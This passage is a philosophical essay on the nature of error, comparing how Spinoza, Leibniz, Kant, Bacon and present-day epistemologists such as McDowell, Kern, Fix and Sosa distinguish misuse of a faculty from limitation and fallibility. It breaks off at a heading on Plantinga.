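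Spinoza admits that people suspend judgement, but he thinks that suspending judgement is itself a perception, in which a person sees that she does not perceive the matter adequately. This can happen even in sleep, when we dream that we are dreaming. If the clerk with the blotted page stops at the smudged 7, he does so because the figure strikes him as doubtful. Descartes would say that the clerk must still decide whether to hold back, but Spinoza thinks that seeing the figure as doubtful is already holding back.

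Descartes and Gassendi had disputed how far the will extends. Spinoza grants that it extends beyond clear and distinct ideas but denies that it extends beyond perception in general. He also accepts the odd consequence that, with no will to break ties, a man who felt equally hungry and thirsty, with food and drink equally far away and nothing else in his mind, would stay where he was and die.

### Falsity as a lack of knowledge

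If every idea carries an affirmation, Spinoza needs to explain why some affirmations are false. He holds that nothing positive in an idea makes it false. According to proposition 35, falsity consists in the lack of knowledge that goes with inadequate ideas, which are partial or confused.

Spinoza's example is the sun, which looks about two hundred feet away. We may later learn that it is more than six hundred times the earth's diameter from us (the true figure is nearer 12,000), but it still looks just as close. The image depends on how the sun affects our bodies, and learning astronomy does not change that. Since the image stays the same after the error is corrected, Spinoza concludes that the error lay in the person's ignorance of the true distance and of why the sun looks near, not in the image itself.

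Spinoza gives the belief in free will as another case of error. People are aware of their actions but ignorant of the causes, so they think their actions have none. If he is right, Descartes's confidence that he could freely give or withhold assent was itself an error of this kind.

Spinoza says explicitly that error differs from ignorance, though his theory may seem to confuse the two. Bodies, he says, know nothing but do not err. His theory can explain the difference if we take error to require both an idea that affirms something and the absence of any idea that would check it. Suppose a shepherd sees the sun and believes that it is near, while his neighbour sees the same thing but realises that he can't tell how far away it is. Both are ignorant of the distance, but only the neighbour knows that his idea of it is inadequate. The shepherd errs because he lacks that knowledge.

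A belief that is true by luck is harder for Spinoza to account for. If a lamp on a dark hillside looks two hundred feet away to the shepherd and happens to be at that distance, his belief is true even though he lacks the same kind of knowledge as he did about the sun. This lack explains why he was liable to go wrong, but not why his belief about the sun is false and his belief about the lamp is true. That depends on where the sun and the lamp are. Spinoza could answer that the shepherd doesn't know how far away the lamp is, but a belief can fall short of knowledge without being false.

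Descartes had called error a privation, a lack of knowledge that the person ought to have, like a blind man's lack of sight and unlike a stone's. Spinoza rejects the contrast in a letter of 1665 to Willem van Blijenbergh. He argues that we call a blind man deprived of sight because we compare him with other people or with his own past, but given the causes that made him as he is, sight no more belongs to him than to a stone. He says in the *Ethics* that confused ideas follow from their causes with the same necessity as clear ones.

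So although Spinoza still calls error a privation, in his system it amounts to a limitation. The shepherd has no defect and has misused nothing. Spinoza welcomes this result, and recommends his doctrine partly because it teaches people not to hate, mock or be angry with anyone. But the doctrine leaves him little to say to an employer who thinks the clerk, unlike the shepherd, should have known better.

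Spinoza says that when people miscalculate, they have one set of figures in their minds and another on the paper, and that if we could look into their minds we would find no mistake. He compares them to a man he had recently heard shouting that his hall had flown into a neighbour's hen. Nobody thought the man believed it. Spinoza's account is plausible for a clerk who thinks 378 and writes 368. But a clerk can also carry 1 instead of 2 in his head, and then the figure in his mind is wrong too. If he knows his tables and how to carry, it is hard to say what knowledge he lacks, unless every lapse of attention counts as a lack of knowledge.

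### Leibniz on errors of calculation

The German philosopher and mathematician Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz took mistakes like the clerk's as his model for all error. In *Animadversiones ad Cartesii Principia*, a set of remarks on Descartes's *Principles* that he drafted in 1691 and was still revising in 1699, he denies that error depends more on the will than on the intellect. He says we judge because something appears to us to be so, not because we will it. He calls the claim that the will is wider than the intellect more clever than true. Our wishes can affect our beliefs, but only indirectly, when without realising it we come to think that we see what we want to see.

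This puts Leibniz between Descartes and Spinoza. According to *Leibniz on error* (2016), he wanted to keep will and perception distinct, unlike Spinoza, but he took over Spinoza's idea that a perception asserts itself unless another perception opposes it. His views on where falsehood first enters are less settled. In the *Discourse on Metaphysics* he says that all our perceptions are true and that only judgements can be false, because they "come from ourselves." *Before judging* contrasts this with other texts in which he allows that appearances can be false before anyone judges, and attributes to him a three-stage account of perceptual error in which imagination is central.

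In his remarks on Descartes, Leibniz compares errors in reasoning to errors in calculation. Through inattention or faulty memory, a person calculating leaves out a figure, puts in one that does not belong, skips a line while adding up, or thinks he has done a step that he has not done. Similarly, people who are reasoning don't pay enough attention when they are tired or distracted, or they misremember and treat as proved something that they have only heard repeated often, thought about intently or wished to be true.

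Leibniz can distinguish error from ignorance more easily than Spinoza could. He says that when something fails to come to mind through no fault of ours, we are ignorant rather than mistaken. A clerk who cannot remember whether he has checked the total is ignorant, and will probably check it. If he seems to remember checking it but did not, he is in error. His false memory takes the place of the missing knowledge, which explains how a gap produced a wrong answer.

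Leibniz's remedies for error also come from arithmetic. He recommends going slowly, repeating the work, redoing it by another method, and dividing a long argument into parts so that one can rest and check each part separately. He thinks this more useful than Descartes's rule of accepting only what is clear and distinct, which he says does little good without better criteria for clearness and distinctness than Descartes gave. He would rather accept only first principles and what valid arguments prove, and he counts the layouts of algebra and account books among the valid forms. This partly answers Gassendi's complaint that people cannot tell clear perception from what merely seems clear, because a second clerk can check whether a column adds up without knowing how clear it seemed to the first.

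People often have to act quickly, and then they need presence of mind, the habit of stopping to ask themselves what they are doing. Leibniz compares this to the attendant who used to remind King Philip of Macedon that he was mortal. But he insists that noticing is not in our power, because whether the reminder occurs to us depends on the state of our mind at the time. He says the same of suspending judgement, which he attributes to the intellect prompting itself. We can use the will only to prepare the mind beforehand, by studying other people's losses, learning from small losses of our own, and practising a method until the right thought comes unprompted.

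So Leibniz allows the will a part in error, but before the mistake is made. If it never occurred to the clerk to check his sum, he did not misuse anything at that moment, though he may have neglected to form the habit of checking. This is close to Watson's view that a person can be answerable for lacking self-control that she could have developed. If the clerk did think of checking and signed anyway, then on Leibniz's theory he is excused for believing the total was right, since it appeared right to him, but not for choosing to sign.

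### Kant on interference

Kant started from the difference between error and ignorance. He gives his account in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781) and in a handbook of logic that his former student Gottlob Benjamin Jäsche compiled from his notes in 1800. In the handbook he says that the limits of our understanding explain why we are ignorant of so much, but not why we err. Similarly, a ruler that is too short for a table leaves the measurement unfinished rather than wrong, and the person measuring can see that it is unfinished.

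Kant thought it puzzling that error happens at all. The understanding, our power to apply concepts and make judgements, works according to laws, and he held that no natural power departs from its own laws by itself. A judgement that fully agrees with the laws of the understanding contains no error, so a person who had only an understanding would never err. The senses cannot err either, because they do not judge. Since we have no other source of knowledge, Kant concludes that error arises from "the unnoticed influence of sensibility on understanding," where sensibility is our capacity to receive impressions of things. A person mistakes something that merely inclines him towards a belief, such as how a thing looks from where he is standing, for a ground that supports it.

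Kant explains the result by a comparison with mechanics. A moving body keeps to a straight line unless another force diverts it, and if two forces act on it at an angle, it takes the diagonal between them. If someone strikes a ball northwards and at the same moment eastwards with a tenth of the force, it will roll about six degrees east of north. The northward push was not at fault, and someone who saw only the ball's path might not suspect the eastward one. Kant wants us to treat a false judgement as a diagonal and work out what understanding and sensibility each contributed. Suppose someone sees a large moon on the horizon and judges that it has grown. His understanding contributes a sound principle, that what looks bigger from the same distance usually is bigger, and his senses contribute the moon's apparent size. Kant holds that there is some truth in every error, because the understanding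 always contributes something.

Stephenson's *Kant on Non-Veridical Experience* draws mainly on Kant's *Anthropology* to explain how this could work in perception. Kant counts imagination as part of sensibility because it can bring back earlier impressions. When Macbeth sees a dagger that is not there, he is recalling old impressions and applying the concept of an object to them as he would to fresh ones. He may be unable to tell the two kinds apart. In an illusion, where there is an object but it looks like something else, the person misapplies an ordinary concept such as "dagger." Stephenson distinguishes having such an experience from judging in the full sense, which he regards as the free act of a conscious agent. Macbeth can therefore see the dagger and know that it is not real. This leaves a free act between appearance and belief, much where the Stoics had placed it.

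Kant's claim about laws is the weakest step in his argument. A clock that loses ten minutes a day still obeys the laws of mechanics but fails to meet the standard for clocks. Kant needs the laws of the understanding to be both laws that it cannot help following and standards that a correct judgement meets. He could say that a clock runs slow only because dust or friction interferes with it, but a clock can also run slow because its maker cut a wheel badly. Kant assumes in this passage that the understanding has no such built-in defect, whereas Descartes had at least argued that his maker would not have given him a defective faculty.

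Kant also describes people whose errors do not seem to come from interference. Elsewhere in the *Critique of Pure Reason* he says that a physician, judge or ruler may know many excellent rules, well enough to teach them, and still stumble in applying them. Such a person may lack the natural power of judgement, in which case no rule "can ensure against misuse," or may have had too little practice with real cases. The first is a lack in the faculty, despite Kant's word "misuse," and the second is a lack of training. But if limits explain only ignorance, a physician who cannot recognise measles should be unable to say what is wrong with his patient. To explain why he diagnoses chickenpox instead, Kant would have to add another influence, such as haste or the memory of the last child he saw.

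### Transcendental illusion

Kant's remarks on interference introduce a long discussion of what he calls transcendental illusion, which he distinguishes from two more familiar kinds. A logical illusion is a fallacy that looks valid because someone has not paid attention to the rule, and it disappears once he does. An optical illusion persists even when we know about it, so the rising moon still looks larger than usual to an astronomer who knows that it isn't. Transcendental illusion also persists, but it concerns things that nobody could ever see, such as the world as a whole.

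It arises from the way people ordinarily explain events. They look for an event's cause, then for the cause of that, and so on. Never to stop looking is a good rule, but people easily mistake it for the fact that a complete series of causes exists, which must either have a first member or go back without end. Kant thinks we cannot know that there is such a series, because nobody experiences it as a whole. One of his examples is the thought that the world must have had a beginning in time. This thought seems to describe a necessity in things, but the necessity lies only in how we have to organise our thinking.

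Kant believes that people cannot avoid such questions because they come from the nature of human reason, which, he writes in the preface, "falls into this difficulty without any fault of its own." A person who feels that the world must have had a beginning has the illusion, but he is in error, and at fault, only if he goes on to judge that it did. Similarly, the astronomer and Spinoza's educated observer, to whom the sun still looks near, have an illusion without making an error.

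Transcendental illusion does not seem to fit Kant's theory of error. He says that all error comes from the influence of sensibility, but this illusion seems to come from reason itself. According to Omer Lipsker's *Sensibility and Transcendental Illusion*, Michelle Grier concluded in an influential book that Kant's opening paragraph gives an account of error separate from his account of transcendental illusion.

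Lipsker tries to keep the two together by giving "sensibility" a wider meaning. In his logic lectures and notes, Kant lists imagination, inclination, habit, haste and miscalculation among the sources of error that belong to sensibility. Lipsker argues that they belong there because we acquire them, or they become active, through our dealings with the world of the senses, even if they do not originate in sensation. He adds that Kant traces transcendental illusion to similar causes, namely the prejudice that the things we experience exist just as they appear, independently of us, a need for completeness, and our moral hopes. It is hard to see how a faculty of abstract thought could have a prejudice or a hope, but a human being who has learned to reason in ordinary life can have both. On this reading, the illusion is unavoidable because it always arises in the course of experience, yet people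 can correct it because it is not part of the structure of reason.

The proposal explains why Kant thought that a critique of reason could do any good. However, as Lipsker admits, this wide sense of "sensibility" is hard to reconcile with the narrow one that Kant uses elsewhere in the *Critique*. The wide sense also makes the theory less informative. If sensibility includes every habit and hope that might lead a person astray, then tracing error to sensibility tells us little more than that error comes from something other than good reasoning. Miscalculation is a particularly unhelpful item on the list, since it is itself an error that needs explaining.

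Kant suggests a simpler answer towards the end of the book. He says that ideas such as that of the world as a whole deceive us only when we misuse them, and he puts the fault in judgement, never in reason. The idea of the world as a whole is useful as long as people treat it as a direction to keep looking for causes, and they misuse it when they treat it as a description of something they have found. This clears reason of blame but brings back the notion of misuse.

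### Whether the influence could have been noticed

The word "unnoticed" in Kant's formula also suggests that the person ought to have noticed. In the logic handbook, Kant says that the understanding is in a sense responsible for its errors, because it lets sensibility mislead it through inattention. He blames nature for our ignorance but us for our errors, which come from our inclination to judge even where our limits leave us unable to. Descartes could have said the same, so Kant seems to have explained how people come to misuse a sound understanding rather than found an alternative to misuse.

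Whether the charge is fair depends on whether the person could have attended to the influence. A clerk who accepts 368 because he is in a hurry to get home can easily ask himself whether that is why the figure looks right. Macbeth is less able to check, if he cannot tell recalled impressions from fresh ones. Kant grants in the *Anthropology* that misleading appearances partly excuse the understanding, even if they do not justify it. Philosophers before 1781 who argued about the beginning of the world also have a good excuse. If Kant is right, the illusion is natural to everyone, so by Watson's comparison with normal self-control they did not fall short of what people could expect of them. Someone who has read the *Critique* and accepted its argument has less excuse.

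Kant replies that no error is strictly unavoidable, since a person can decline to judge, except on matters where he must judge. But to decline at the right moment, the person must already suspect that something is influencing him, and Leibniz had denied that we can produce that suspicion at will.

Attention also causes trouble for Kant's claim about laws. If attention is a natural power, on his principle it does not fail by itself, so something must have interfered with it. That interference presumably went unnoticed too, which requires another failure of attention, and so on without end. Kant could stop the regress by admitting that attention sometimes fails without interference, but then he would have no reason to deny that the understanding can do the same. Leibniz does not face this problem, because he never claimed that a mind left to itself will always work correctly. He thought that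 people get tired, lose track, and sometimes don't have the thought that would have prevented their error.

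## Error as the failed exercise of a sound but fallible capacity

Leibniz accepted that a sound mind sometimes errs even when nothing interferes with it. Several present-day philosophers agree, and they explain this by what a capacity is. The ability to multiply is the ability to get products right. Everyone who can multiply sometimes gets them wrong, but nobody has a separate ability to do so. On this view, an error is an imperfect exercise of a capacity and does not by itself show that the capacity is faulty.

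### Thrasymachus's craftsman and Aristotle's doctor

Thrasymachus, a teacher of rhetoric, defends an extreme version of the idea in the first book of Plato's *Republic*. He claims that justice is whatever benefits the stronger, meaning the rulers, and that subjects act justly when they obey. Socrates points out that rulers sometimes mistake their own interests and give orders that harm themselves. Thrasymachus replies that a ruler who makes a mistake is not, at that moment, a ruler. He thinks it is loose talk to say that a doctor or an accountant made a mistake. Strictly speaking, he argues, no craftsman errs as a craftsman, because craftsmen err only when their knowledge fails.

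Frost (2012), in *Mental Capacities and Their Imperfect Exercises*, describes a baseball player who catches an easy high ball and then fumbles another just like it. Frost says that the player exercised her ability both times, the second time badly. It is hard to believe that she lost the ability for a few seconds and regained it in time for the next catch. Thrasymachus's view faces the same difficulty with the clerk who wrote 368. If the clerk was not exercising his skill when he went wrong, the skill remains free of error, but he must have lost it halfway down a column and regained it on the next line. His slip would also be no more an exercise of arithmetic than the guess of a man who never learned to multiply.

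In book Theta of the *Metaphysics*, Aristotle says that some powers can be exercised in two ways. A hot thing can only heat, but medicine can produce either health or disease, because someone who knows what makes a body healthy also knows what would ruin it. Both are exercises of the power, rather than its success and its failure. Since the same knowledge serves both ends, Aristotle says that desire or choice determines which one the doctor pursues. But medicine is a power to heal and only incidentally a power to harm, because a doctor understands disease as a lack of health.

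A doctor who poisons a patient on purpose misuses his knowledge, much as people misuse their hands in Augustine's example, but he makes no medical error. Aristotle's theory explains this kind of misuse well, but not mistakes. As Frost observes, a surgeon who wants to kill may fumble the fatal cut, and people who believe something false do not usually want to. Mistakes therefore need an account that does not depend on what the agent chose.

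### McDowell and Burge on fallible capacities

In *Perception as a Capacity for Knowledge*, McDowell (2011) defines a capacity as fallible if its possessor can exercise it without doing what it is a capacity to do. This definition doesn't limit what a fallible capacity can be a capacity to do. Even the best golfers miss some eight-foot putts, but they still have a capacity to sink them, and they do sink them when all goes well.

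McDowell thinks that philosophers who turn to perception forget that a fallible capacity can still give conclusive support for a belief when it works well. His main example is Tyler Burge. On his reading, Burge argues that because all our perceptual capacities are fallible, an experience can never give a belief more than inconclusive support. Suppose a woman sees a green apple in daylight and later takes a yellow apple for a green one under a coloured lamp. If Burge is right, even her experience in daylight leaves open the possibility that the apple is some other colour. McDowell replies that in daylight she has the apple's greenness in view, which she could not have unless the apple were green. Under the lamp she only seems to have greenness in view. Her mistake there shows that her capacity is fallible, but not that her experience in daylight gave her inconclusive support.

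McDowell rejects the natural objection that, because she did not notice anything wrong under the lamp, she can't tell the two cases apart and so can't know in daylight that all is well. He argues that a rational being who can see how things are can also know that she is seeing it. This self-knowledge is fallible in the same way, so its failure under the lamp does not show that it fails in daylight. Longworth (2018), in *Kern on Knowledge and Fallible Capacity*, gives the parallel that a sober man can tell that he isn't very drunk, even though a very drunk man may be unable to tell that he isn't sober.

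The argument shows that a fallible capacity could give conclusive grounds for belief, but not that perception is such a capacity. Burge could accept all the claims about golf and still say that perception is a capacity to form impressions that are usually accurate.

McDowell also distinguishes fallibility from carelessness. If a capacity were infallible, only carelessness could lead a person to confuse a good exercise of it with a bad one. Human perception is fallible because some of its failures would escape even a careful person's notice at the time. Someone who overlooks an obviously purple lamp has misused her eyes, but an error that no amount of care would have prevented involves no such misuse. This contradicts Descartes, who promised that a person careful enough to follow his rule of right use need never be deceived.

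### Kern on unfavourable circumstances

In *Sources of Knowledge*, Andrea Kern develops a similar view into a theory of how knowledge differs from error. She holds that we have a rational capacity for knowledge, which gives us grounds that guarantee the truth of what we believe. When someone knows that there is a tree in the courtyard, her capacity fully explains her knowledge, but when she gets it wrong, the explanation must also include some unfavourable circumstance, such as fog.

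Kern criticises Sosa for allowing that a competence can fail even when a person exercises it in the right conditions. She argues that success in those conditions would then be luck, and that knowledge can't be luck. Hazlett (2017), in a review of her *Sources of Knowledge*, answers that expert shooters may hit the target nine times out of ten in ideal conditions, and nobody would say they hit it only by luck. Their skill doesn't guarantee any particular hit, but he sees no reason why knowledge should require such a guarantee.

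If Kern is right that a capacity cannot fail in favourable circumstances, then something unfavourable must have happened whenever a baseball player fumbles a catch. Frost distinguishes three possibilities. In prevention, someone keeps her from getting near the ball. In interference, a shove, a hiccup or a heart attack spoils the catch. In a mistake, she lets her glove drop while glancing at third base. The glance is part of how she goes about catching the ball, and a coach could teach her not to do it. Kern could call the glance an unfavourable circumstance too, but then the circumstances would include the player's own inattention, and citing them would no longer clear her of blame.

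Another way to avoid attributing the error to the capacity is to say that the player's attention interfered with it. Frost compares this to a craftsman blaming his tools. When a cat leaps and falls short, it would be odd to say that its nervous system got in its way, as though the cat were separate from its nervous system and would otherwise have made the jump. The comparison is persuasive, but Frost admits to having no direct argument that there must be fallible capacities.

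Longworth doubts that fallibility creates the problem Kern sets out to solve. Kern's paradox is that perceptual knowledge seems to need experiences that guarantee the truth, yet our liability to error seems to show that our experiences are compatible with falsehood. Longworth asks why the fault should lie in the experience. The taste of a Haut-Médoc might give a drinker everything he needs to recognise it, and he might still judge it to be a Cabernet from Aconcagua because he is careless or untrained. To establish the paradox, Kern would need errors that no reflection could detect, such as perfect hallucinations, and a reason to think that ordinary experience gives no better grounds than those cases do. Longworth's example also shows that judging badly on good evidence need not be misuse, since an untrained drinker, unlike a careless one, may have done his best with the palate he has.

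A second question is whether exercising a rational capacity involves a decision. Kern says that a typical exercise manifests a decision about the right thing to do. This fits a skier who straightens his legs at the right moment. But a person who hears a sentence in her own language can't help understanding it, and Longworth thinks it misleading to speak of a decision in that case or in recognising a face. Kern replies that the capacity only has to guide the understanding, without a separate act of deciding beforehand. But if that is all "decision" means, a listener who mishears a word hasn't made a decision we could blame her for.

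In *Trouble with Knowledge*, Bakhurst (2018) objects to Kern's claim that a person knows only when her belief is a perfect exercise of the capacity. Kern says that exercises range from perfect to failed, so some must succeed without being perfect. Bakhurst therefore suggests calling successful exercises "adequate" rather than "perfect". If the clerk lost his place twice and still reached 378, he would have multiplied correctly but not very well, so a right answer doesn't prove that the capacity was exercised well.

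Bakhurst has a related worry about Kern's account of children. According to Kern, a small child does not yet fully possess the capacity for knowledge, because without the concept of a badger she cannot explain that she knows there is one over there because she sees it. But an adult who had never heard of badgers would lack the concept too, and nobody would call his capacity for knowledge imperfect. Bakhurst suggests that the child must lack a grasp of how seeing something explains knowing it, while the adult's missing concept is only a limitation on his capacity.

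### Lavin's problem about the power to go wrong

The same issue arises for action, where it threatens the authority of rational principles. Philosophers commonly hold that a principle can govern a person only if she can violate it. When an American drives on the left, he is at fault and the traffic law still applies, whereas a supposed law of gravity would be false if fruit fell faster than it allowed.

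In *Practical Reason and the Possibility of Error* (2004), Douglas Lavin argues that the requirement that anyone subject to a principle be able to violate it conflicts with constitutivism, a popular account of where principles get their authority. He attributes the requirement to Christine Korsgaard, who says that imperatives are addressed to beings who may follow them or not. Constitutivism derives the standards for action from what it is to act. On this view, acting consists partly in taking sufficient means to one's ends, so anyone who acts is already committed to doing that. But if being subject to this principle requires a power to violate it, then the capacity to act is partly a capacity to follow the principle and partly a capacity to break it. Acting would then no more commit a person to following the principle than to breaking it.

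In *The Error Condition*, Fix divides the argument into two cases. First, suppose a person has one capacity to comply with a principle and another to deviate from it, and either can determine what she does. She needs to know which to use. Any answer is itself a principle, and she can ask whether to comply with that one or deviate from it, so the only instruction she ever gets is to do something or not do it. Nobody could violate that instruction, so it can't guide anyone. Now suppose she has a single capacity to do both. Her instruction is then to do the thing and also not do it, which can't guide anyone either, because nobody could obey it.

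Lavin responds by weakening the requirement. He says a principle can govern an agent as long as some kind of action would violate it, whether or not that agent could perform the action. Fix thinks this only moves the problem, because an action of that kind must be possible for some agent, and violating the principle is still something an agent does, on a par with following it.

### Fix's answer

Fix begins by distinguishing capacities from vulnerabilities. A woman has the capacity to walk, and she is vulnerable to being blown up by a bomb. Walking is an activity, which she can do well or badly and can get better at. Exploding is not an activity, and there is no such thing as exploding correctly. The standard for exercising a capacity is to do what it is a capacity to do, so the capacity itself sets the standard. For example, if someone is given 36 and 18, the answer 54 is right if he is adding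 but wrong if he is dividing, when he should get 2.

Tripping, unlike exploding, seems to depend on an ability, since only something that can walk can trip. Fix says that a trip is an imperfection that can occur when someone walks, rather than a second activity or the exercise of a separate ability to trip. We can explain walking without mentioning trips, but we need to know what walking is to see why a trip counts against it, whereas a burp would spoil a song but not a walk. Fix quotes Gilbert Ryle, who said that the ability to spell is a competence while the possibility of misspelling is only a liability.

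On this account, the capacity to act is only a capacity to comply with the principles of action. Someone who fails to take the means to her end exercises that same capacity imperfectly. The principle keeps its authority because no second capacity competes with this one, and it can still govern her because she can go wrong. Fix therefore keeps the requirement that Lavin weakened but rewords it. A principle governs a person's action only if she can violate it in acting, and the error need not start with a mistake in thinking. He borrows Austin's example of a soldier who turns left when his sergeant orders a right turn, though he is paying attention and knows his right from his left.

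Lavin had another reason for weakening the requirement. If every agent must be liable to error, it seems that no agent could be perfectly rational. Fix answers by distinguishing internal imperfections, such as a false step, from external ones, such as a sinkhole in the road. An internal imperfection shows that the agent has not fully developed the capacity. A perfect agent would have no internal imperfections but would still be subject to external ones. She might build a sandcastle well above the highest tide ever known and lose it to a wave from an undiscovered volcano. Depending on the world would not make her successes accidental, any more than depending on oxygen makes breathing accidental.

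This answers Lavin's problem, since a capacity to follow a principle includes no instruction to break it. But the capacity may still have some defect. On Fix's account, the clerk's carrying error would show that he has not fully developed his skill at arithmetic, though that skill could still be sound by the ordinary standard, which requires much less than perfection. Austin went further and held that human abilities are liable to fail occasionally for no reason. Fix agrees about failures due to bad luck, but not about those due to bad form. When a champion golfer misses one easy putt in a season, it is hard to see what besides the miss would show that her skill was underdeveloped.

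Deliberate wrongdoing raises a further difficulty. Fix notes that a doctor may kill through lack of skill or through malicious use of it, and he regards both as signs of a badly developed capacity to act. But he leaves intentional violations for another occasion. A doctor who poisons a patient doesn't seem to fail, since he does exactly what he set out to do. Fix could say that the doctor's medical technique is excellent and his capacity to act is corrupt, but he would then have to explain how an imperfection can be something a person does on purpose. The same problem arises with a clerk who remembers the rule about checking and decides to ignore it.

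### Sosa's archer

Sosa's theory covers both skills and the decision to use them. Greco sets out the theory's main terms in a review of *Epistemic Explanations*. A shot is accurate if it hits the target, adroit if it is skilful, and apt if it hits because it is skilful. If one gust blows a skilful shot off course and another blows it back onto the target, the shot is accurate and adroit but not apt. Like the driver, an archer needs to be in proper shape and a proper situation. Sosa's archer, Diana, also has to choose her shots, and a shot is fully apt only if she competently judges that it would be apt and lets that judgement guide her.

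Suppose Diana releases the arrow perfectly and a sudden gust carries it wide. Her shot was adroit, and it missed because of her situation, not because she misused her skill. But Frost points out that golfers are supposed to allow for prevailing winds, and surely archers are too. So if the wind has blown from the left all afternoon and Diana doesn't bother to adjust her aim, she has misused her skill.

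If a skilled archer misses because she is drunk, she still has her skill but is in no shape to use it. She may be unable to shoot any better while drunk, so the fault is in her decision to shoot, when she could have put the bow down, or in her earlier decision to drink, rather than in how she draws the bow. This is misuse unless someone spiked her drink and she had no way of noticing.

A beginner who misses because she has no skill has a limitation and is not misusing a skill. If her arrow happens to hit, the shot is accurate but not apt.

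Now suppose that Diana is sober, the air is still, and she chooses a target at a distance where she hits one time in twenty, although she could have moved closer. She shoots as well as anyone could and misses. Her choice of shot was reckless. This is the clearest misuse of the four because she was competent to judge the distance and had an easy alternative, and she was responsible for using neither. It would have been a misuse even if she had hit the target, since the shot would still not have been fully apt.

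A target can also be a bad choice because it isn't worth hitting, or because it would be wrong to hit it, as with a neighbour's dog. According to *Sosa's Epistemology in Perspective*, Sosa treats the choice of target separately, distinguishing the assessment of a belief as knowledge from what he calls intellectual ethics, which covers the choice of questions. A person may know a trivial fact perfectly well and still have been wrong to spend a week finding it out. Similarly, an archer who aims at the dog and hits it perfectly makes no error of archery, and is in the same position as Aristotle's poisoner.

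Sosa thinks judging is an attempt of the same kind. As Greco explains, a quiz contestant who guesses is only trying to say something true, while a cancer specialist giving a diagnosis is trying to get it right through her competence. To judge is to attempt what the specialist attempts. Suspending judgement shares the aim of affirming an answer only if one would do so aptly. Someone who answers a question she is in no position to answer is therefore like Diana shooting from too far away. This view keeps what is plausible in Descartes's rule without his demand for certainty, since Diana may reasonably take a shot she might miss.

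An agent also doesn't have to check everything first. Sosa says that a fielder playing under floodlights isn't negligent in assuming they will stay on, unless something suggests otherwise. He also imagines a fighter pilot, Simone, whose superiors often test her in a simulator so realistic that she believes she is flying. If she judges in the simulator that she is over the sea, she is wrong, but it would be hard to accuse her of misusing her judgement, because she had no sign that the cockpit wasn't real.

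These terms do not by themselves distinguish misuse from other failures. A reviewer of Sosa's *Judgment and Agency* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews points out that we can also assess a mechanism's performance as accurate, adroit and apt. Sosa says that judgement differs because a person chooses to judge, whereas a heart does not choose to pump blood. The reviewer complains that Sosa doesn't explain what choice adds to a complicated mechanism. Charging Diana with misuse requires that explanation, because a heart can perform badly without misusing anything.

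### Whether a failure can count against a capacity

This approach can seem to protect any claimed capacity from counterevidence. Suppose a dowser who says he can find water with a hazel twig digs ten dry holes. He explains that each was an imperfect exercise of a sound capacity, or that the ground was unfavourable. Thrasymachus could not object, because he holds that a practitioner of a craft never errs in so far as he is a practitioner.

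McDowell's definition specifies what would count as success and failure if the dowser had the capacity, but gives no reason to believe that he has it. To show that he does, he has to find water more often than he would by chance and in varied conditions, as Smith's raft of possibilities requires. The baseball player's fumble was the failure of a real ability because she had made the same catch a moment before.

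Repeated failures can also be evidence of a defect. Suppose that Diana hits nine times out of ten in good conditions and that her shots are independent. She should then miss three in a row only about once in a thousand sets of three. If she does so on a calm day, sober and with a sensible target, her coach has reason to suspect a defect in her skill, though a single miss would have been very weak evidence of one. Sosa can accept this because he requires competences only to be reliable. It is harder for Kern to accept. If a capacity never fails in favourable circumstances, every failure suggests that the circumstances were bad, so she needs a way to identify bad circumstances without relying on the failure.

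The dowser might still defend his claim by adding conditions, for instance that the twig works only when nobody is watching. Sosa's appeal to what a community cares about rules out conditions that one man invents for himself, but a village of dowsers might accept the excuse. Requiring him to state his conditions before he digs would be safer.

Frost has a more specific requirement, that to call a failure a mistake, we must be able in principle to explain how the agent's own activity ruled out success, as the lowered glove did. This requirement is useful, but Frost adds that if we can't find such an explanation, we have good reason to blame interference or the conditions instead. That is too generous to the dowser. After ten dry holes that nobody can explain, it is more likely that he has no capacity to find water.

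Defining a capacity by its success makes it hard to tell a sound capacity from a damaged one. A clerk with a brain injury may still be able to add and multiply when there is nothing to carry, but get other totals wrong. If arithmetic is the capacity to calculate correctly, those errors are failures to do what it is a capacity to do, and so are a healthy clerk's occasional slips. The definition doesn't settle how often a healthy clerk should be right. That requires a standard for the faculty itself, which some philosophers take from its proper function.

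## Error that comes from the faculty itself

The English philosopher Francis Bacon thought that even a healthy human mind reflects nature badly. In *The New Organon* (1620), he compares the understanding to an uneven mirror that "distorts and discolors the nature of things" by mixing its own nature with theirs. On this view, even a person who uses the understanding carefully will get a distorted picture. Kant would later argue instead that the understanding never goes wrong by itself and that sensibility pushes it off course.

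### Bacon's four kinds of idol

Bacon calls the false notions that take hold of people's minds "idols". The idols of the tribe come from human nature. People expect more order than they find, so astronomers assumed that the heavenly bodies move in perfect circles. Once people have adopted an opinion, they notice whatever supports it and pass over the rest, a habit psychologists have since studied in the laboratory. People also believe what they would like to be true, and they do not think beyond what they can see.

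The other three kinds have more specific sources. The idols of the cave come from a person's temperament, upbringing and reading, as when alchemists built a science on a few experiments with a furnace. The idols of the marketplace come from words. Bacon complains that people use "wet" so loosely that flame is wet in one sense and glass in another. The idols of the theatre are philosophical systems and bad rules of proof, which Bacon says are not innate. People learn them from others and accept them openly.

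The idols of the tribe are the best evidence that the faculty itself is at fault. A friend with a different upbringing can correct an idol of the cave, but she will share the idols of the tribe because they come from human nature. Bacon asks us to imagine men trying to move an enormous stone column with their bare hands. When they fail, they send for more men, then pick out the strongest, then oil their limbs like athletes. Any sensible onlooker would tell them to use a machine. Bacon thinks scholars who rely on talent, numbers and skill in debate make the same mistake.

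Francis Bacon proposed a method of induction that moves gradually from particular observations to general principles and gives special weight to cases that go against a theory. He tells of a man who was shown a picture, hanging in a temple, of people who had made vows to the gods and survived a shipwreck. The man asked where he could see the people who had made vows and drowned. Suppose that 30 of every 100 sailors who made vows survived, and so did 30 of every 100 who made none. A visitor could not discover that the vows made no difference, however carefully he studied the picture, because it shows only those who made vows and survived. He would also need records of those who made vows and drowned, and of those who made none and either survived or drowned.

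Descartes could reply that the visitor did not have to draw any conclusion from the picture. That is true, but suspending judgement would only have kept him from error, and Bacon wanted people to make discoveries. Bacon also says that a person's wishes sometimes affect his intellect without his noticing, so he has no warning that he should hold back. Still, Bacon believes that people who know about the idols can do something to protect themselves. A scholar who has read Bacon and keeps collecting only favourable cases is misusing his mind in a way that the temple visitor may not have been.

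The idols of the tribe are less clearly defects. If every human understanding distorts, there is no sound one to use as a standard. Bacon contrasts the idols of the human mind with the ideas in God's mind, but humans are not supposed to have minds like God's, so by that comparison the idols might be only limitations. To call them defects, we need to know what the human understanding is supposed to do.

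### Plantinga's conditions

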